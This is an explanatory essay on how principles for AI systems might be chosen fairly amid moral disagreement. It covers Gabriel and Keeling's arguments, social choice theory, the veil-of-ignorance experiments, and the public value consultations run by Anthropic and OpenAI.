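Many developers have aimed for assistants that are helpful, honest and harmless, three criteria set out in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper by researchers at Anthropic. The paper argues that an assistant which always meets these criteria towards a group of people will try to satisfy the group's interests, including their interest in not being harmed or misled. It concedes that this is vague and leaves open whether the assistant should go by preferences, idealised preferences, well-being or ethical rankings, and whether it should serve users, developers or humanity. It adds that what the criteria mean will depend on which of those rankings one chooses. A developer who adopts them therefore still has to choose among something like Gabriel's six targets, since helping the gambler could mean moving the money or talking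 him out of it.

In their 2024 chapter, Gabriel and Keeling grant that the three criteria have worked well for chatbots. But they object that the criteria do not settle what to do when a person's interests conflict, as when someone wants something that is bad for his long-term health. Conflicts between people are even harder to resolve. For example, if the partner asks the assistant where the rent money went, an honest answer may violate the gambler's privacy.

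Gabriel and Keeling took this further in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), published in *Philosophical Studies*, where they make two objections to these criteria and to the idea that AI should follow human intentions. First, neither approach gives enough guidance to systems that work in many areas of life and affect many parties. Second, both rest on the wrong kind of justification, because they do not take seriously the need to justify a system's actions to the people affected, who hold different beliefs about value. The gambler's intention may be a good enough reason for him, but it does not justify the system's actions to his partner. The developer's view that those actions were harmless is not much better, because it does not explain why she should accept the developer's judgement about her money. Gabriel and Keeling argue instead that AI should follow principles that come out of a fair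 process.

Someone who thinks intent alignment is enough can accept the objection about guidance and leave it to the law to protect the partner. The law may not protect her much, since many joint accounts allow either holder to withdraw everything. But that rule is also a reason to doubt that the problem is specific to AI.

Keeling and Gabriel promise "a complete set of principles for AI" in one summary of the paper, but only a fuller set in another. The second claim is easier to believe, because written principles sometimes favour different answers, as Buyl and colleagues found. Principles produced by a fair process can conflict just as those written by a company can.

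Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models goes some way towards justifying its rules by explaining the reasons for many of them. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a forum post, praises these explanations, arguing that a smart model that understands the reasons should behave better in new situations. Gabriel and Keeling instead want reasons addressed to the people the model affects. Those people can read Anthropic's reasons, but that does not make the process for choosing the rules fair.

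Travis LaCroix of Durham University replies to the 2025 paper in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. LaCroix argues that people could agree on a fair procedure and still get a misaligned system, because engineers may train it on a poor substitute for the chosen goal. The main example is predictive policing, whose stated purpose is to reduce crime. The systems learn from arrest records, which reflect where the police have been more than where crimes happen. The systems send officers back to the same neighbourhoods, the officers make more arrests there, and the new records make those neighbourhoods look dangerous again. The people affected may not have enough information to notice. LaCroix also doubts that any real procedure can be completely legitimate, since people with more power, expertise and information will influence it more.

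Bad data and missing information do not refute Gabriel and Keeling, who claim that AI systems should follow fairly chosen principles, not that every system will succeed. The point about power is more damaging because, if alignment means following principles that come from a fair process and no existing process is fair enough, a developer who has to train a model this year does not yet know what to align it with.

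## Choosing principles fairly when people disagree

Gabriel looks for a fair process because he doubts that anyone can settle which principles AI should follow by finding the true moral theory. He thinks it very unlikely that any current theory captures the whole truth about morality. Each of the main Western theories either has implications that most people would find hard to accept or leaves too much undecided. Even a true theory would not be enough, because other people might not believe it.

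Suppose a developer correctly concludes that eating meat is wrong and trains a household assistant that refuses to order any. Many customers read the developer's argument carefully and remain unconvinced. Rawls thought evidence and argument were unlikely to bring all reasonable people to agree about how to live. He called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. With this assistant, the customers would have to live with a moral view they reject. Gabriel describes this as imposing values on people, and fears that with powerful technologies it could lead to forms of domination.

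The developer could try to be more modest by spreading its confidence over several moral theories and choosing whatever does best across all of them. Gabriel replies that other people would spread their confidence differently, so the developer would still have to persuade them. He therefore asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles for AI without moral agreement.

### Objections to the move from truth to fairness

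MichaelA, who reviewed the paper online, accepts much of it but is not convinced by this argument. The flaws of present theories do not rule out a better one, which people might find after a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible. Disagreement today also does not show that people could never be persuaded. If people did find the true theory, they would probably have far more advanced AI or be more intelligent by then, and most of them might accept the theory once they saw the reasons for it. Anyone who still disagreed might be reasoning badly.

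A comment under the review offers Gabriel some support. Someone who proved an open mathematical conjecture probably could not explain the proof to a random person, and a moral proof might be no easier to explain. People accept theorems on the word of mathematicians, but they do not accept any group's word about morality in the same way.

MichaelA is right that Gabriel overstates his case when he writes that there would be "no way of reliably communicating this truth", since two sentences later Gabriel says only that persuasion is unlikely. But MichaelA also thinks AI should not rely on anyone finding the true theory, and a developer who has to train a model now has neither the theory nor a public that accepts it. The objections leave open what people should do after a long reflection, but they don't give the developer of the household assistant a reason to go ahead.

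A commenter also asks what "fair" means, and suggests that Gabriel may be looking for morality under a different name. Some people think fairness requires equal shares, while others think people who work harder should get more. Gabriel's text contains a partial reply. He uses "fair process" to mean one that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, and the parties only have to agree on principles for AI, not on how to live. The developer and the meat-eaters could both accept that neither should write the rules alone.

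Choosing principles through a fair process requires much less agreement than a full moral theory does, but it is still a moral position. Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which someone who believes in rule by a religious elite would reject. In a 2022 article on justice and AI, he argued that in some settings AI systems must also promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. A libertarian might accept the fair process but reject this further requirement.

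### Principles that people already share

One way to find fair principles is through an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Within one country, AI could follow the principles of justice that citizens endorse. Critics of American parole algorithms already appeal to such principles when they call the algorithms unfair. But a whole society can support an oppressive practice, and AI may cross borders as the internet does. Gabriel therefore thinks we may need principles with global support.

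His best candidate is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see them as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because these rights have worked well in practice. Supporters can find justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

However, the most widely supported rights give the least guidance. Nearly everyone accepts a right not to be tortured, but this does not help a hospital's AI system decide which of two patients to treat first. A right to health care would help more, but such rights have much less support. Human rights are also mainly about how states treat people, so somebody has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

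Another approach is to compare the ethical codes that companies, governments and other bodies have written for AI. Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 of these documents in 2019 and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed substantially on what these principles mean, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. For example, according to *AI4People*, a framework from 2018, the Montreal Declaration connects justice with ending discrimination, the Asilomar principles call for "shared prosperity", and a European ethics group wants to protect social insurance. A company could satisfy the first by removing bias from its hiring software and do nothing about the other two.

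Gabriel accepts that people can have different reasons for supporting a principle, but he sees a problem when they agree on a word and mean different things by it. Companies also wrote more of the 84 documents than any other type of organization, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. He concludes that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature.

### Adding up people's views

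If people disagree, they could vote. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision, shows why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose three equal-sized groups vote on how a model should answer disputed political questions. Under rule A it summarises both sides, under rule B it declines to answer, and under rule C it gives its own view.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
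|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every rule therefore loses to another by two to one, so the majority has no favourite. If the organisers hold the vote in rounds, they can decide the result by choosing the order. C wins if they start with A against B, and A wins if they start with B against C.

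Not every disagreement produces a cycle like this. If group 2 ranked A above C, for example, A would beat both of the others. But the problem goes beyond majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting a few mild conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result.

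Gabriel distinguishes two ways to use social choice for AI. In one, continuous aggregation, a system would keep collecting people's ethical preferences and combine them each time it makes a decision. He sees serious obstacles to this. People's preferences are often inconsistent and depend on how the options are described, and maximising preference satisfaction takes no account of who gets what. The system would also need rules for whose preferences count and how to compare them, which no method of aggregation can supply.

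The alternative is to have people discuss and vote on basic rules, a kind of constitution, and leave the details to others. Gabriel is more hopeful about this because people who have voted for a rule have actively endorsed it, which can make it legitimate as well as justified. Voting cycles can still occur, and somebody has to decide whether individuals or states should vote. Following Sen, he accepts that no voting system will be perfect and hopes that public debate will show which proposals stand up best. That seems reasonable, since countries pass constitutions despite Arrow's theorem. But they have courts and parliaments for this, and there is no equivalent for a model that people use all over the world.

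### Choosing without knowing one's place

Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society or their own moral beliefs. Since they cannot tell which principles would favour them, they have to choose on general grounds. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of the last idea, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned.

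Suppose people behind the veil of ignorance have to choose between two ways of running an AI system that affects three people. The first gives the three people 10, 10 and 1 units of well-being, and the second gives them 6, 6 and 4. The first has a higher average, 7 compared with about 5.3, but its worst-off person gets 1 unit instead of 4. Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose the second because they would focus on how the worst-off person fares.

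The economist John Harsanyi disagreed. As *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) recounts, he thought the choosers would try to raise average well-being. A self-interested chooser with an equal chance of ending up in each place can expect 7 units from the first arrangement and nearly 2 fewer from the second. MichaelA makes the same objection to Gabriel, and would not want to give the worst-off extreme priority because everyone else could lose a lot.

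MichaelA adds that people who care only about the average often still have reason to help the poor, who benefit more from the same amount of money. If the numbers in the example were incomes, and each doubling of income added the same amount of well-being, the second arrangement would have the higher average well-being. The dispute is therefore about cases where helping the worst-off lowers average well-being. Rawls replied that people behind the veil have no basis for assuming equal odds, and that they would not risk ending up in a position they might find intolerable. Harsanyi's argument is hard to answer if the choosers care only about themselves and know the odds.

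### An experiment with the veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested which principles people choose. They recruited 2,508 people in the UK through an online platform and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees with the help of an AI assistant. Some fields had more trees than others, and a bigger harvest earned a bigger bonus, up to £1.50. The participant chose the assistant's principle, which was either to help the players in the poorest fields or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those in the richest. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, but in every study except the fourth, the researchers told participants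 that these players were people.

The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high behind the veil.

| Study | What was different | People recruited | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Same as study 1, with more people | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants played a live game | 891 | 2.2 |
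| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

A chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) shows the likelihood of choosing to help the worst-off as a little under 75 per cent behind the veil and a little under 25 per cent without it. Those figures imply an odds ratio of about 9, as in study 1. The two large studies, which give a more reliable estimate, found a much smaller effect.

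Gabriel and McKee also write that the pattern appeared in all five versions, but the result of study 5 does not match this. In that study, participants saw bar charts of who would get what, but not the sentence about helping "the players who are most disadvantaged". The study was small and could have missed a modest effect. Still, the wording may partly explain the pattern, and anyone who used the veil to choose real principles would have to decide how to word them.

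The researchers then asked participants which principle they would choose if they played again in a new field, this time knowing which field they would have. They were most interested in people who would now gain by switching. In study 2, among those who had first chosen to help the worst-off, 66 per cent of the veil group kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Among those who had chosen the biggest harvest, only 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the others kept to theirs. The veil made people more likely to stick to helping the worst-off, but not to their choices in general. The veil group was also more likely to keep to its choices in studies 1 and 3, but there was no significant difference in studies 4 and 5.

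Another explanation, based on Harsanyi's objection, is that people behind the veil were just afraid of getting a poor field. If so, cautious people should have been more likely to choose to help the worst-off. In study 1, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil. Political orientation explained 2.5 per cent on a liberal-conservative scale and 1 per cent on a left-right scale. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2 per cent.

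That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off will naturally call the choice fair. The low figure for risk is better evidence, although few people are likely to worry much about losing £1.50.

The experiment shows that many people do not choose as Harsanyi predicted, at least when little is at stake. Because they had only two options, it does not show that they want to give the worst-off absolute priority. In some earlier experiments, people preferred a rule that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, surveyed this literature and found that people choose differently behind a veil than when they decide on behalf of a society. They concluded that a majority would not necessarily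 support policies that favour the worst-off.

The experiment also tested only part of Gabriel's idea. His veil hides people's moral beliefs as well as their position, but these participants knew what they believed. Their politics made little difference to how they shared out trees, which is encouraging, but they might have divided more sharply over abortion or free speech. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Weidinger and Gabriel called the study a proof of concept and said that choosing principles for AI would still require democratically legitimate methods.

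### Asking the public

Gabriel says a good process for choosing principles should be fair and include everyone willing to cooperate. The principles it produces should be concrete enough to guide a system, leave few gaps and stay acceptable over time. Two AI companies have consulted the public about their models' values, but neither consultation comes close to meeting all of these criteria.

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted.

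The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, and included those that scored above a cut-off of about 0.72. If 95 per cent of the larger group but only 40 per cent of the smaller group agreed with a statement, about three-quarters of all participants would support it, but it would score 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 and be left out. A statement that 86 per cent of each group agreed with would score 0.74 and be included.

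The scoring gave the smaller group something close to a veto, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group, such as people with a rare disability, had no such protection.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and mathematics. The researchers did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

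The scoring rule also removed the hardest questions. According to Anthropic's blog post on the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, one rejected statement put the common good ahead of individual rights and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both were left out of the constitution because the groups disagreed about them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

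For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI instead had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four possible replies to each of a series of sensitive requests. A language model ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

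In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria for good answers that participants in the same study had written or rated. Many of these criteria conflict. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria for each request, but they warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

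In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this when they used language models to draw a constitution from people's written values and reasons. They grouped the general values so that each sizeable body of opinion kept some representation. This protects minorities better but makes the principles more likely to conflict.

OpenAI's consultation was more concrete than Anthropic's because people judged actual answers. Neither was very inclusive, since Anthropic's covered only Americans who already knew something about generative AI and OpenAI's required people to read English. Both companies also asked people only once, so neither consultation shows whether participants would still accept the results after living with them.

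Both efforts fall furthest short on fairness. Huang and colleagues present their method as a possible step towards the fair process Gabriel wants, because every participant could speak and vote on equal terms with the others. But in both cases the company had more power than the participants, since it set the questions and decided what to do with the answers. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules. The credits of Anthropic's 2026 constitution list company staff, several Claude models and outside reviewers, but mention no public vote.

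Gabriel also wants a process that can cope with widespread moral error, since people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal. Consultations are badly suited to this, because a mistake everybody shared would get a perfect score under Anthropic's scoring rule. The veil of ignorance does better when the mistake comes from self-interest, because a slave owner who might turn out to be a slave has a reason to oppose slavery. But *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* points out that people behind the veil rarely consider that they could be a cow. If the developer of the household assistant is right about meat, people behind the veil would probably not notice.
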